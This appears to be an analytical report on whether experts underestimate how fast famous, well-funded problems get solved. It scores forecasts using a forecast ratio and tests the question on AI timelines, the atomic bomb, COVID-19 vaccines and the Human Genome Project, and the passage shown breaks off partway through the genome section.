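# Are well-funded, widely known open problems solved sooner than experts predict?

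## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

Anyone who forecasts progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has to judge how long unsolved problems will take to solve. Some of these must be solved before we can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Forecasters rely on indirect signs, such as the pace of past progress, the opinions of specialists and the effort going in. A common argument is that when a capability is missing, everyone in the field knows it, and companies are spending billions of dollars to get it, it will arrive sooner than the experts say. People who argue this usually believe that experts have been too pessimistic about such problems before.

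The whole argument rarely appears in one place, but *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, comes close. Aschenbrenner discusses the "data wall", the prospect that developers will run out of text on which to train language models, and expects the AI companies to "invest billions of dollars and their smartest minds into cracking it". He argues that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, got past every supposed wall of the previous decade. His best guess is that it will get past this one too, though he sees "a very real chance" of a stall. He mentions expert predictions only in passing, when he writes that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, did so "decades before it was thought possible", without citing a forecaster or a forecast.

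Scott Alexander made a more careful argument from effort in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He considers the case where AGI needs an invention as large as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. He starts from Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for waits of unknown length: if *a* years have passed, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). Nine years had passed since the transformer, which gives even odds of a successor within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander expects it somewhat sooner because the number of AI researchers has grown faster than in any previous science. Ordinary growth would not justify this adjustment, because he thinks that in most fields the growing number of researchers and the shrinking supply of easy discoveries roughly cancel out. However, his argument adjusts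 a rule of thumb and does not involve any date predicted by an expert.

The belief that experts underestimate the speed of progress also appears in discussions that don't involve funding. In July 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland wrote in *Personal forecasting retrospective* that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. A commenter replied that since the forecasts had all underestimated progress, human-level AI would probably come faster than expected too. Lifland advised against relying heavily on so few cases and cited an earlier analysis of AI questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus, which had found weak evidence that forecasters overestimated progress.

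### Three claims inside the argument

This report separates the reasoning into three claims. The speed claim is that money and attention make research go faster. The pessimism claim is that experts underestimate how fast funded research will go. The comparative claim is that experts make this mistake more often, or more severely, for funded and famous problems than for other problems. A problem is "funded" here if spending on it is large for its field or has risen steeply, and "famous" if people outside the specialty know it is open and want someone to solve it.

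To conclude that a capability will arrive sooner than experts say, one needs the pessimism claim. To conclude that this will happen *because* the problem is famous and well funded, one also needs the comparative claim. The speed claim alone supports neither conclusion, since experts may already have accounted for fame and funding in their forecasts.

The data wall shows how little a single success can establish. In September 2024, three months after Aschenbrenner's essay, OpenAI introduced a model trained to reason at length. Abram Demski describes the method in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with TsviBT. Developers let a model attempt problems whose answers a computer can grade, then train it on the successful attempts, which reduces its dependence on human-written text. A well-funded industry thus quickly found at least a partial way around a well-known obstacle.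 This is only mild evidence for the speed claim, because nobody knows how long the same discovery would have taken on a tenth of the budget. It doesn't support the pessimism claim, because the one specialist Aschenbrenner quotes on the matter, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had already guessed that data would not be a blocker.

Even the speed claim is disputed, at least in the strong form that AI forecasts need. TsviBT (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, discusses an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman. Shulman argues that computing power for machine learning has been growing about four times as fast as in most of the field's history, so researchers are passing quickly through the range of resources that AGI might need, and the chance of AGI in any one year is unusually high. TsviBT accepts this inference only if every necessary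 input is growing. In TsviBT's view, original thinking about the nature of intelligence is a necessary input that has grown much less, partly because many new researchers work on variations of the same ideas and partly because some insights have to wait for earlier ones. Demski replies in the later dialogue that AI developers can fail and keep trying new fixes for as long as the money lasts. Much of the disagreement is about whether many parallel attempts would find the missing piece.

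Experts may be too pessimistic because, to be sure that a technology will not arrive, they would have to rule out every possible design, including those nobody has imagined. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes this point, though it is otherwise very doubtful about early AGI. Experts know well which approaches are blocked, and more funding lets more people try others. However, the same paper lists overly optimistic forecasts, including those for self-driving cars, which forecasters wrongly promised in 1958 and again in 2016. The explanation is plausible, but supporting the claim would also take a track record of expert predictions that proved too pessimistic.

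### The forecast ratio

To compare forecasts about very different problems, one needs a common measure. The forecast ratio is the actual time to solution divided by the forecast time, with both counted from the date of the forecast:

forecast ratio = (date solved − date of forecast) ÷ (date predicted − date of forecast)

A ratio below 1 means that the solution came sooner than predicted. For example, Lifland's retrospective reports that in July 2022 Lifland's median date for an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2033, about 11 years away. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal. That took 3 years, so the ratio is 3/11, or about 0.27. Lifland had only just moved the median from 2047 to 2033. Measured from July 2022 as well, the 2047 forecast would give a ratio of 3/25, or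 0.12.

A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks a solution is as likely as not, so even a forecaster with perfect judgment will see about half of all solutions arrive early. It would therefore take a large majority of low ratios, not just one, to prove a bias. Averaging the ratios in the ordinary way can also mislead. A solution that arrives in a quarter of the predicted time has a ratio of 0.25, and one that takes four times as long as predicted has a ratio of 4. Their ordinary average is 2.1, which suggests strong optimism even though the two errors balance. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1, which correctly shows no bias on balance.

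Using this ratio, we can show with numbers how the three claims differ. Suppose two equally hard problems would each take 40 years with ordinary effort, and heavy funding cuts one of them to 20. The table gives four ways experts might have forecast them.

| What the experts do | Funded problem: forecast, actual, ratio | Ordinary problem: forecast, actual, ratio | Claims that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
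| Allow correctly for the money | 20, 20, 1.0 | 40, 40, 1.0 | Speed |
| Expect too much from the money | 10, 20, 2.0 | 40, 40, 1.0 | Speed |
| Are too pessimistic about everything | 40, 20, 0.5 | 80, 40, 0.5 | Speed, pessimism |
| Ignore the money | 40, 20, 0.5 | 40, 40, 1.0 | Speed, pessimism, comparative |

Funding halves the time to a solution in every row, including the one where the experts are far too optimistic. The result for the funded problem is the same whether experts underestimate progress on all problems or only fail to account for funding. Only the result for the ordinary problem differs between these two cases, so a list of famous early successes, however long, cannot establish the comparative claim.

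The table also leaves out a combination. If funded problems were at 1.2 and ordinary ones at 2, the comparative claim would hold in a sense, because experts would be less optimistic about funded problems than about ordinary ones. But the funded problems would still be solved later than experts predicted.

Experts who ignore funding are making a constant-effort forecast, which assumes that the people, funds and methods on a problem will stay roughly as they are. If the comparative claim is true, this assumption is the most natural explanation. It also limits how much anyone should correct a forecast today, because forecasters who have already accounted for the spending don't need to adjust for it again.

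### What a fair test needs

Most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdotes. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observed that writers who think it feasible list old forecasts that look prescient, while writers who think it hopeless list embarrassing ones. This is selection bias, in which some cases are more likely than others to be remembered or counted. People are more likely to retell the story of an expert who called something impossible a year before it happened than that of an expert who correctly predicted it would take thirty years. One sceptical reader of Alexander's essay, commenting at Astral Codex Ten, asked for a careful comparison with the many technology predictions that failed.

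Testing the claim requires at least a forecast that somebody recorded before the outcome, in words precise enough to check. Muehlhauser gives one example that is precise enough and one that isn't. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked, and it was wrong, because the figure was about 370. No one can score a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 without first deciding what "reliable" means. The forecaster's stated confidence also matters. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%.

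The claim should be tested against forecasts, not targets, deadlines or remarks made for effect. In *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of a standard textbook published by OTexts, Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos distinguish predicting the future as accurately as possible from saying what one would like to happen and from planning how to bring it about. If a research agency sets 2035 as its target for a cure and delivers in 2040, the miss reflects the agency's ambition and perhaps its need to impress a legislature. Deadlines have the same defect, since managers set them to make people hurry. Remarks made for effect tend to be too pessimistic. Ernest Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine", which the physicist Leo Szilard took as a provocation, contains no date or probability to score. Counting targets as forecasts can therefore make experts look too optimistic,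 while counting dismissive remarks can make them look too pessimistic.

The claim also needs to specify whose predictions count. In this debate, "expert" sometimes means a specialist in the problem and sometimes a superforecaster, a person with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments who may know little about the subject. Other forecasts come from volunteers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who recorded their predictions in advance, as a test requires. But the organisers found them mainly through a newsletter and posts on X, and the group leaned towards junior people who expected AGI fairly soon, so their errors may not match those of the profession as a whole.

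Testing the claim also requires a definition of "solved". Benchmarks make this easy but are narrow, since a system can pass the test while the problem the test was meant to represent stays open. Without some such measure, people will almost certainly disagree about whether a problem has been solved. For example, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release, would get solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The prediction has a clear date, but it is unclear what would count as satisfying.

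We also need to know when the funding arrived. If it arrived after the forecast, the forecaster may not have expected it, which could explain why the problem was solved early. If it was already in place, the forecaster should have taken it into account, so an early solution suggests some other mistake in the forecast. Funding that arrived only once the solution was in sight explains little, if any, of the speed.

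The requirement that people most often forget is to count the problems that are still unsolved. Their time to solution is unknown, which statisticians call censoring, and leaving them out makes experts look too pessimistic. Suppose that in December 2016 experts predicted that each of ten problems would take 20 years. Any that researchers have solved by December 2026 will have a ratio of actual to predicted time of 0.5 or less, however good the forecasts were, because only ten years have passed. Unsolved problems still put a lower limit on the ratio. A problem that experts in 2006 expected to be solved by 2016, and that is still open today, already has a ratio of at least 2.

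When a list of questions is fixed in advance, readers can count the ones that remain unresolved. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023, so 42 are missing from the results. Nobody knows how many cases are missing from a list of famous breakthroughs. Such exercises are rare at longer range. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, found assessments of long-term forecasts to be almost non-existent.

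All of this requires deciding which past problems resemble the present one. Forecasters call these problems the reference class, and the frequency or speed of an outcome among them the base rate. Choosing a reference class is harder than it sounds, as Linch (2020) warns about outside views in general in *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020*. The commenter who answered Lifland had used a self-described "very sketchy" dataset of grand technical challenges and got a median of about 35 years for human-level AI, before adjusting for the speed of recent progress. A list with more mathematics or medicine might well have given a different number.

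For the comparative claim, the reference class must also include problems that were neither famous nor well funded. The comparison is difficult because research money isn't distributed at random. Investors like problems that look nearly solved, while governments often fund those that cheaper efforts have failed to solve. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, quoted by Dwarkesh Patel in *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term*, sees the present spending on AI as a sign of difficulty. If companies must pay experts billions of dollars to write training examples for particular skills, Millidge reasons, the underlying methods are weaker than they look. Millidge's expected date for AGI moved slightly later. Investors can also be wrong. *We could hit a wall* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saw "elements of irrationality" in the AI boom.

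Funding may cause problems to be solved early, or it may go to problems that would have been solved early anyway. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to predict when a problem will be solved, as long as the pattern is reliable. But it matters a great deal to someone who forecasts an earlier solution because a problem's budget has doubled.

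## Do the best-known examples of mistaken experts support the claim?

Writers on AI most often cite experts' mistakes about nuclear physics and aviation. The philosopher Toby Ord used three of these in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 but was running a reactor within four years. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, then flew in 1903. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had used the same cases earlier, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has used Fermi's. Michael Aird collected these passages in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020) and asked how much they prove.

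Ord concludes only that we shouldn't bet our lives on confident denials by eminent scientists. The pessimism claim requires actual forecasts that predicted a solution later than it came, and the comparative claim also requires that the problem was heavily funded.

### What Rutherford, Fermi and Wright said

On 11 September 1933, Rutherford opened a discussion among physicists at the British Association's meeting in Leicester. The subject was atomic transmutation, the changing of one element into another. Researchers had recently learned to split light atoms by firing protons at them. According to the Times report reproduced in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, Rutherford granted that a collision could release far more energy than the proton supplied, but he expected no gain on average. He called the process "a very poor and inefficient way of producing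 energy" and said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine". The post defends this as a reasonable verdict on proton beams, and nobody has since built a power station that works that way.

*Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s account of the meeting, gives the warning one sentence in a long summary and also predicts that the neutron will become "a very powerful weapon of research". Newspapers made the remark sound firmer. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in the Otago Daily Times, printed it under the words "A theory exploded" and said that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. Rutherford may not have meant what he said. The historian John Jenkin, quoted in the Backreaction post, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might unlock the energy and played down the prospect because he feared a terrible new weapon.

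Szilard's idea was to use neutrons instead of protons. A neutron has no electric charge, so the nucleus doesn't repel it. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, those could split two more atoms, then four, and the reaction would sustain itself. In a draft memoir, *England 1933*, Szilard recalled having this idea on a walk through London in the autumn of 1933, while pondering Rutherford's statement. He didn't say it was the next morning, and Ord concedes in a footnote that the timing is uncertain. Szilard also didn't know which element would work. He suspected beryllium, according to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, and found little support for a research programme. The right element was uranium, and Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered its fission only in December 1938.

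Fermi made his remark in private, early in 1939, according to Szilard's posthumously edited *Reminiscences* (1968). Szilard had asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Fermi that fission might release neutrons and so make a chain reaction possible. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said there was only a "remote possibility", which he told Rabi meant ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Fermi was estimating the probability that a chain reaction was possible at all, and he did not predict when one would be achieved.

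Only Wright named a length of time. In 1908 he told the Aéro-Club de France that in 1901 he had said to his brother Orville "that men would not fly for 50 years". If his account is accurate, the forecast ratio is 2/50, or 0.04, an enormous error. But the only evidence is his own recollection seven years later, when he was already famous for flying.

### The exchange over the examples

Aird agreed with most of what Ord and Yudkowsky conclude and objected only to the weight they put on these stories. Rutherford's speech provoked Szilard's idea, so it is less surprising that the two came so close together. Fermi's estimate of 10% may have been a good one, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, and we would need many more of his predictions to tell. Wright, who was not publishing a forecast, may have been venting frustration to his brother, or he may have embellished or misremembered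 the story.

Aird's more damaging objection is that four cases (he includes the world's surprise at Hiroshima) are a small sample, and that people probably chose them because they supported the argument. Anyone looking for expert blunders would find four even if experts were nearly always right. Aird also suggests that people's repeated use of the same unclear cases is weak evidence that clear ones are hard to find, though he did not search for any.

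Several readers disagreed in the comments. One argued that the link between Rutherford and Szilard strengthens Ord's case, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would prompt a great discovery. Aird conceded that he might have been wrong to think the link weakened the evidence. The episode does show how unpredictable research can be, but unpredictability widens the range of possible dates in both directions, so it gives no reason to expect an early solution.

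The same commenter added that if expert denials regularly backfired, that would be more alarming than anything Ord had claimed. A denial can only provoke people who hear it, so denials might backfire more often with famous problems. Yudkowsky describes a conference where people had to name something AI would not be able to do soon. They knew that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room and might have his company work on whatever they named. Aird expects other errors and a weak tendency towards accuracy to mostly outweigh this effect across forecasts in general. Szilard's example supports him to some extent, since a denial provoked Szilard but he still had to wait five years for somebody else to discover fission.

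On Fermi, another commenter replied that a badly worded estimate misleads the public as much as a wrong one. Even if Fermi meant ten per cent, he still thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, less than four years before he produced one, so he must have lacked most of the relevant information. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the story in 2025 in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online companion to their book on AI risk. They have met people who defend Fermi by supposing that he reasoned carefully, for instance from the fact that the Earth has never blown itself up in such a reaction. They find this defence unconvincing because any such reasoning led to a false conclusion. This is a fair warning about plausible arguments for impossibility, but it doesn't show how often experts who say ten per cent turn out to be wrong.

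Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI, offered the best defence of small samples. If there have been only 100 really important inventions, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2% of important inventions surprised almost everyone, however selectively someone picked the two. The arithmetic is right, and 2% may be enough to justify preparing for a danger as large as the one Ord has in mind. But that figure is only a minimum for how often extreme surprises happen, and anyone adjusting a forecast date needs to know experts' typical error.

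Another commenter suspected that critics can always find a reason to exclude an expert's failed prediction, and doubted that these cases are any worse than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century. That may be true, but looser standards would also mean counting the many vague promises that never came true.

### Who was paying when they spoke?

Neither Aird nor his critics asked whether these problems were well funded at the time, and the two nuclear ones were not. Szilard could not find backing in the 1930s, and when Fermi made his remark the US government had no uranium programme. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's first official uranium committee met that October and recommended obtaining 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements. As late as March 1942, Vannevar Bush, the head of wartime research,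 listed contracts totalling only about $2.6 million in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*.

The money that arrived later isn't what proved the pessimists wrong. Fermi's ten per cent was about whether splitting uranium releases enough neutrons, which funding could help people find out sooner but couldn't change. Rutherford's mistake came from not knowing about fission, which no physicist knew about in 1933, rather than from overlooking future funding. Hahn and Strassmann later found fission in an ordinary laboratory, without a large programme behind them.

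Flight was famous and, by the standards of its field, well funded. In 1898 the US War Department gave $50,000 to Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who had already flown unmanned steam-powered models. Langley's full-sized aeroplane crashed into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. Nine days later the Wrights flew in North Carolina, having spent roughly $1,000 from their bicycle business.

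Wright's remark therefore supports the claim, if he remembered it correctly, because it was a much too pessimistic expert forecast about a famous and funded problem. However, the funding went to Langley's team, which failed. Langley had concentrated on a powerful engine and a catapult launch, while the Wrights tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel and taught themselves to steer by flying gliders. One race between two teams can't show that money is useless, but it suggests that fame may help in a way that money doesn't, by attracting people whom no funder would have picked.

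### The atomic bomb after the money arrived

The atomic bomb is a better test of the claim, because scientists and officials wrote down predicted dates while the project was growing. We can compare these with the date of the first nuclear explosion, 16 July 1945.

The British were the most hopeful. The scientists of the MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief", but they concluded that a uranium bomb was practicable. They passed on an estimate from Imperial Chemical Industries that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 if no major unforeseen difficulty arose. The Department of Energy dates their report to July 1941 and summarises the forecast as about two years. According to the department's *Making of the Met Lab*, Bush gave President Roosevelt the two-year figure that October and warned him that the case was not proved.

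American scientists expected a longer wait. In May 1941 the physicist Arthur Compton wrote in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that bombs "can hardly be anticipated before 1945". In November his committee at the National Academy of Sciences (1941) predicted significant quantities of bombs "within three or four years" if the government made every possible effort. By December 1942 Bush was chairing the committee overseeing the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. In its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), his best estimate was that production would start at about the turn of 1945. He was more careful elsewhere in the report, where he saw an extremely small chance of reaching a rate of one bomb a month before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance by mid-1945.

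| Forecast | Made | Date predicted | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUD Committee: material for the first bomb | July 1941 | End of 1943 | 1.6 |
| National Academy of Sciences: bombs in significant quantity | November 1941 | November 1944 to November 1945 | 1.2 to 0.9 |
| Bush's report: best estimate for the start of production | December 1942 | About 1 January 1945 | 1.3 |
| Bush's report: "good chance" of monthly production | December 1942 | By mid-1945 | 1.0 |

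These ratios make the forecasts look slightly better than they were, because most of the predictions were about a supply of bombs and the test used a single device. Even by this measure, the bomb did not arrive clearly sooner than any of these groups expected. The British were too optimistic and the Americans were about right. Bush's "good chance" is as vague as Fermi's "remote possibility", so nobody can say exactly how right he was. Delays continued into the last months. In April 1945 Groves, the general who ran the project, reported in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that scientific difficulties had ended hopes of a plutonium bomb by late spring. At that point he expected a test in early July.

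The forecast for the chain reaction itself was even better. In his May 1941 report, Compton thought researchers might achieve one within 18 months if they had enough support. Fermi, by then working on the problem full time, gave the version with uranium and carbon an even chance. His team made that version work on 2 December 1942, according to the chronology in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. This was about 18 and a half months after Compton's report, so the ratio of actual to predicted time was 1.03.

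Yudkowsky writes that while Fermi's reactor was running in Chicago, people outside the project probably still thought nuclear energy was fifty years away. If so, people who didn't know about the latest results or the spending made large errors, and those who did know made small ones. AI forecasters today can see much of the spending, so their forecasts are more like those of 1941 and 1942 than like Rutherford's remark.

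The project's experts did much worse on cost. In November 1941 the National Academy's committee estimated that plants to separate uranium would cost $50–100 million and everything else about $30 million. Bush raised the total to $400 million a year later, and the final bill exceeded $2 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*. That is at least 15 times the 1941 estimate. Bush said the early increases came about because scientists had found that an efficient bomb needed about 25 kilograms of material instead of 5 to 10, and because the project could safely drop only one of its four production methods, not two or three as it had hoped.

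Most of the extra money went toward guarding against failure. Groves recalled that the project went ahead with three large plants because its leaders expected at least one method to fail completely. None did, although all ran into great difficulties. The project is good evidence for the speed claim, since pursuing only one method on the 1941 budget would very probably have taken longer. But the experts needed many times the money they had asked for just to come close to their own dates, so the project does little to support the pessimism claim.

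One wartime project can't show whether the claim is true in general, and the Manhattan Project was secret, so it provides little evidence about widely known problems. It also faced a real risk of cancellation. Bush warned in December 1942 that without the highest priority for materials and staff, delays might make the bomb not worth pursuing during the war. If Roosevelt had refused that priority, the 1941 forecasts would have been wrong by a wide margin, and few people would now remember them.

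## Which well-funded problems were solved ahead of the forecasts?

The atomic bomb arrived about when its builders expected, or somewhat later. COVID-19 vaccines, the sequencing of the human genome, and cheap solar power are later and better examples of progress ahead of forecasts. All three problems were famous and well funded, and in each, researchers or industry reached a milestone before a date that specialists had put on record. These predictions are of very different kinds, however, and some are better evidence about experts than others.

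### COVID-19 vaccines

On 3 March 2020 Anthony Fauci, the head of the US government's infectious-disease institute, told senators that a Covid-19 vaccine would take "at least a year or a year-and-a-half". He expected a first candidate to enter human trials within about two months. Researchers would then need three months or more to show that it was safe, and a larger trial to show that it worked. His testimony is printed in the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions' *An Emerging Disease Threat* (2021).

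Many vaccine specialists thought Fauci's estimate was too short. In KVIA's *The timetable for a coronavirus vaccine is 18 months*, a CNN story from that spring, Paul Offit, who co-invented a rotavirus vaccine, called it "ridiculously optimistic". Peter Hotez of Baylor College of Medicine and Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins University both expected a vaccine to take longer than 18 months. Their doubts were consistent with past development times, which were 26 years for Offit's own vaccine and about five for the Ebola vaccine. Thompson (2020), in *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?*, put the record for an entirely new vaccine at four years or more. Thompson also quoted Robert van Exan, a cell biologist with decades in the industry, who expected no approval until at least 2021 or 2022 and considered even that "very optimistic".

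Jacobson (2020), in *The race to create a coronavirus vaccine*, reported in April that experts found 12 to 18 months plausible, "or even sooner", so quoting only the sceptics would exaggerate the forecasting error. A survey is better evidence than quotations from either group, because journalists choose whom to quote.

In late June and early July 2020, Kane, Moyer and colleagues asked 28 vaccine specialists when they expected several milestones (*Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, 2020). Their median forecast for a vaccine being available to the general public in the United States or Canada was September or October 2021, and they seemed to regard summer 2021 as the best case. Every American adult was eligible by 19 April 2021, which gives a forecast ratio of 0.6 to 0.7.

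The same team asked about a thousand Americans and a thousand Canadians these questions that summer. The median answers for when a vaccine would be available to the public were August and September 2021 (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022, *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*). The specialists did no better on this question than the typical member of the public, although members of the public disagreed with one another far more than the specialists did.

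#### Did the experts allow for the money?

Fauci could see, at least in part, that the COVID-19 vaccine effort would be unusual. At a White House briefing on 26 March, he said he planned to have companies start production before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked, with the government sharing the cost. The sceptics could also see that the effort was unusual. In Bridge Michigan's *Why coronavirus vaccine takes so long and some possible shortcuts*, Offit contrasted the more than 70 companies working on COVID-19 with the two that had worked on rotavirus.

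However, most of the American money came after these remarks. The government announced Operation Warp Speed, its programme to accelerate vaccines, on 15 May 2020. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a congressional audit, federal departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of the year. This could explain why the forecasts from March and April gave dates that were too late. It can't easily explain the same error in the survey, which Kane and colleagues began more than five weeks after the announcement. By then three candidates were in phase 3, the last and largest stage of human trials. The survey is therefore evidence for the pessimism claim, although it covers only one problem and 28 people, most of them Canadian academics.

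#### How the money saved time

Vaccine developers usually work in sequence. They test a candidate on animals, then on a few dozen people (phase 1), a few hundred (phase 2), and thousands (phase 3), and build up large-scale production near the end. Each stage costs more than the last, and fewer than 10% of the drugs that enter human trials are approved, so a company has good reason to study the results of one stage before it pays for the next. Waiting for results adds years to development, and the government could remove much of the reason to wait by taking on the risk of failure.

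With that risk reduced, companies overlapped the stages. GAO found that every Warp Speed company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before finishing phase 1. One company said it would normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time took three weeks. At least half of the companies also began human trials before completing certain animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the human trials or relied on results from earlier vaccines of the same type.

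Manufacture at risk worked in the same way. Companies made doses while the trials were still running, knowing they would have to throw them away if the vaccine failed. Fauci had said that people might otherwise wait, for example, six months for production after a successful trial. The Gates Foundation said it would pay for factories for seven vaccines even though it expected to use two at most, much as the Manhattan Project had decided to build several plants at once.

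Purchase guarantees dealt with another risk, that a company would develop a working vaccine and then find no buyer. The US government placed orders with Pfizer and Moderna before either had a proven product. It ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion in July 2020 and the same number from Moderna for $2.48 billion in August, according to *Monoclonal antibodies for COVID-19 therapy and SARS-CoV-2 detection*.

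Hotez's team lacked such support. It had a vaccine against SARS, a related coronavirus, ready for human trials by 2016, but could not raise the money to run them. This supports the claim about speed, but the comparison isn't exact because SARS had stopped spreading years earlier. There were no new infections to test the vaccine against and there was little public demand for it.

Money couldn't shorten every step. To find out whether a vaccine works, researchers usually give it to some volunteers and a placebo to others, then wait until enough of them catch the disease naturally. Thompson pointed out in April 2020 that this step would slow down if the pandemic subsided. The pandemic got much worse that autumn, so the trials produced answers quickly. Regulators also accepted less follow-up than usual, authorising the first two vaccines for emergency use after researchers had monitored participants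 for about two months. An application for a full licence typically includes at least six months of follow-up.

#### How much rested on earlier work

The vaccine projects of 2020 built on research into two earlier coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS. That research had identified the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells, as the target for a vaccine. The first two authorised vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. The vaccine's mRNA causes the recipient's cells to make the spike protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Developers could design such a vaccine from the virus's genetic sequence, without growing the virus. Moderna's candidate was therefore in human trials by 16 March 2020, about two months after Chinese scientists published the sequence.

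This speed depended on earlier work by other people. mRNA breaks down easily, so it has to be chemically stabilised and given a protective coating of fat. *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* traces both techniques to decades of research before the pandemic. One company told GAO that it already had more than ten animal safety studies of other vaccines that used the same technology.

Money therefore did not solve the whole problem in a year. But the forecasters had access to nearly all of this history when they made their predictions. The sceptics seem to have used older vaccines, made by slower methods, as their reference class. One reason to do so, as Van Exan noted, was that nobody had ever made an RNA vaccine for humans. The reference class turned out to be wrong, but it was a reasonable choice in April 2020.

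#### The result

The first Americans outside trials received a vaccine on 14 December 2020, and both authorised vaccines had proved about 95% effective. Measured from Fauci's testimony, the ratio of actual to predicted time is 0.78 for his 12-month estimate and 0.52 for his 18-month estimate. The vaccine arrived sooner than he predicted, although his colleagues had attacked his estimate as too optimistic.

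The other predictions are harder to score. Van Exan's ratio ranges from 0.93 to 0.23, depending on which part of 2021 or 2022 he meant. He also spoke of approval, and the first full American approval came in August 2021, within his range, so on a strict reading he was right.

Forecasters were still too cautious in October 2020. For *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions*, McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues (2020) interviewed 16 experts and fed their estimates into a simulation. Their forecast that month gave even odds that a strict regulator would approve a vaccine by the end of April 2021, not counting emergency authorisations. The European Union granted a conditional approval, which counts under their definition, on 21 December 2020. The ratio of actual to predicted waiting time is between 0.3 and 0.4. The experts had expected phase 3 trials to succeed less often than usual, but the trials of the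 two leading candidates both succeeded.

Predictions about production were wrong in both directions. In May 2020 Moncef Slaoui, the scientific head of Warp Speed, promised "a few hundred million doses" by the end of the year, which BioCentury later judged too optimistic by an order of magnitude. McDonnell and colleagues thought that making enough doses for the world's 50 million medical workers would probably take more than a year after approval. By the end of January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses to the US government alone, enough to give nearly 32 million people two doses each.

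### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project set out to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters of human DNA. When it began in 1990, its planners told the US Congress that it would finish by the end of 2005 and cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars. It finished in April 2003 at a cost of $2.7 billion, according to *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) from the National Human Genome Research Institute, which led the American part of the work.

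The 2005 date was a target, so it may not reflect what experts expected. In 2003, NHGRI recalled that many scientists in 1990 were "deeply skeptical" that the project could meet its goals on such a tight schedule and budget. This suggests that the typical expert expected the project to finish after 2005. But NHGRI had an incentive to emphasize that skepticism, and it cited no dated predictions from the skeptics.

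The Human Genome Project's planners accounted for the public money, since they were requesting it. But they could not have known that a private competitor, Celera Genomics, would enter in 1998, intending to sequence the genome faster and more cheaply.

Sequencing machines in the 1990s could read only several hundred letters of DNA at a time. Scientists therefore broke many copies of the DNA into fragments, read them, and used computers to join them where they overlapped. The public project first divided the genome into large pieces and worked out where each one belonged, so that it could share the pieces among laboratories. Hundreds of scientists at 20 centres in six countries eventually took part. Celera skipped this first stage, broke up the whole genome at once, and relied on more computing to put it back together.

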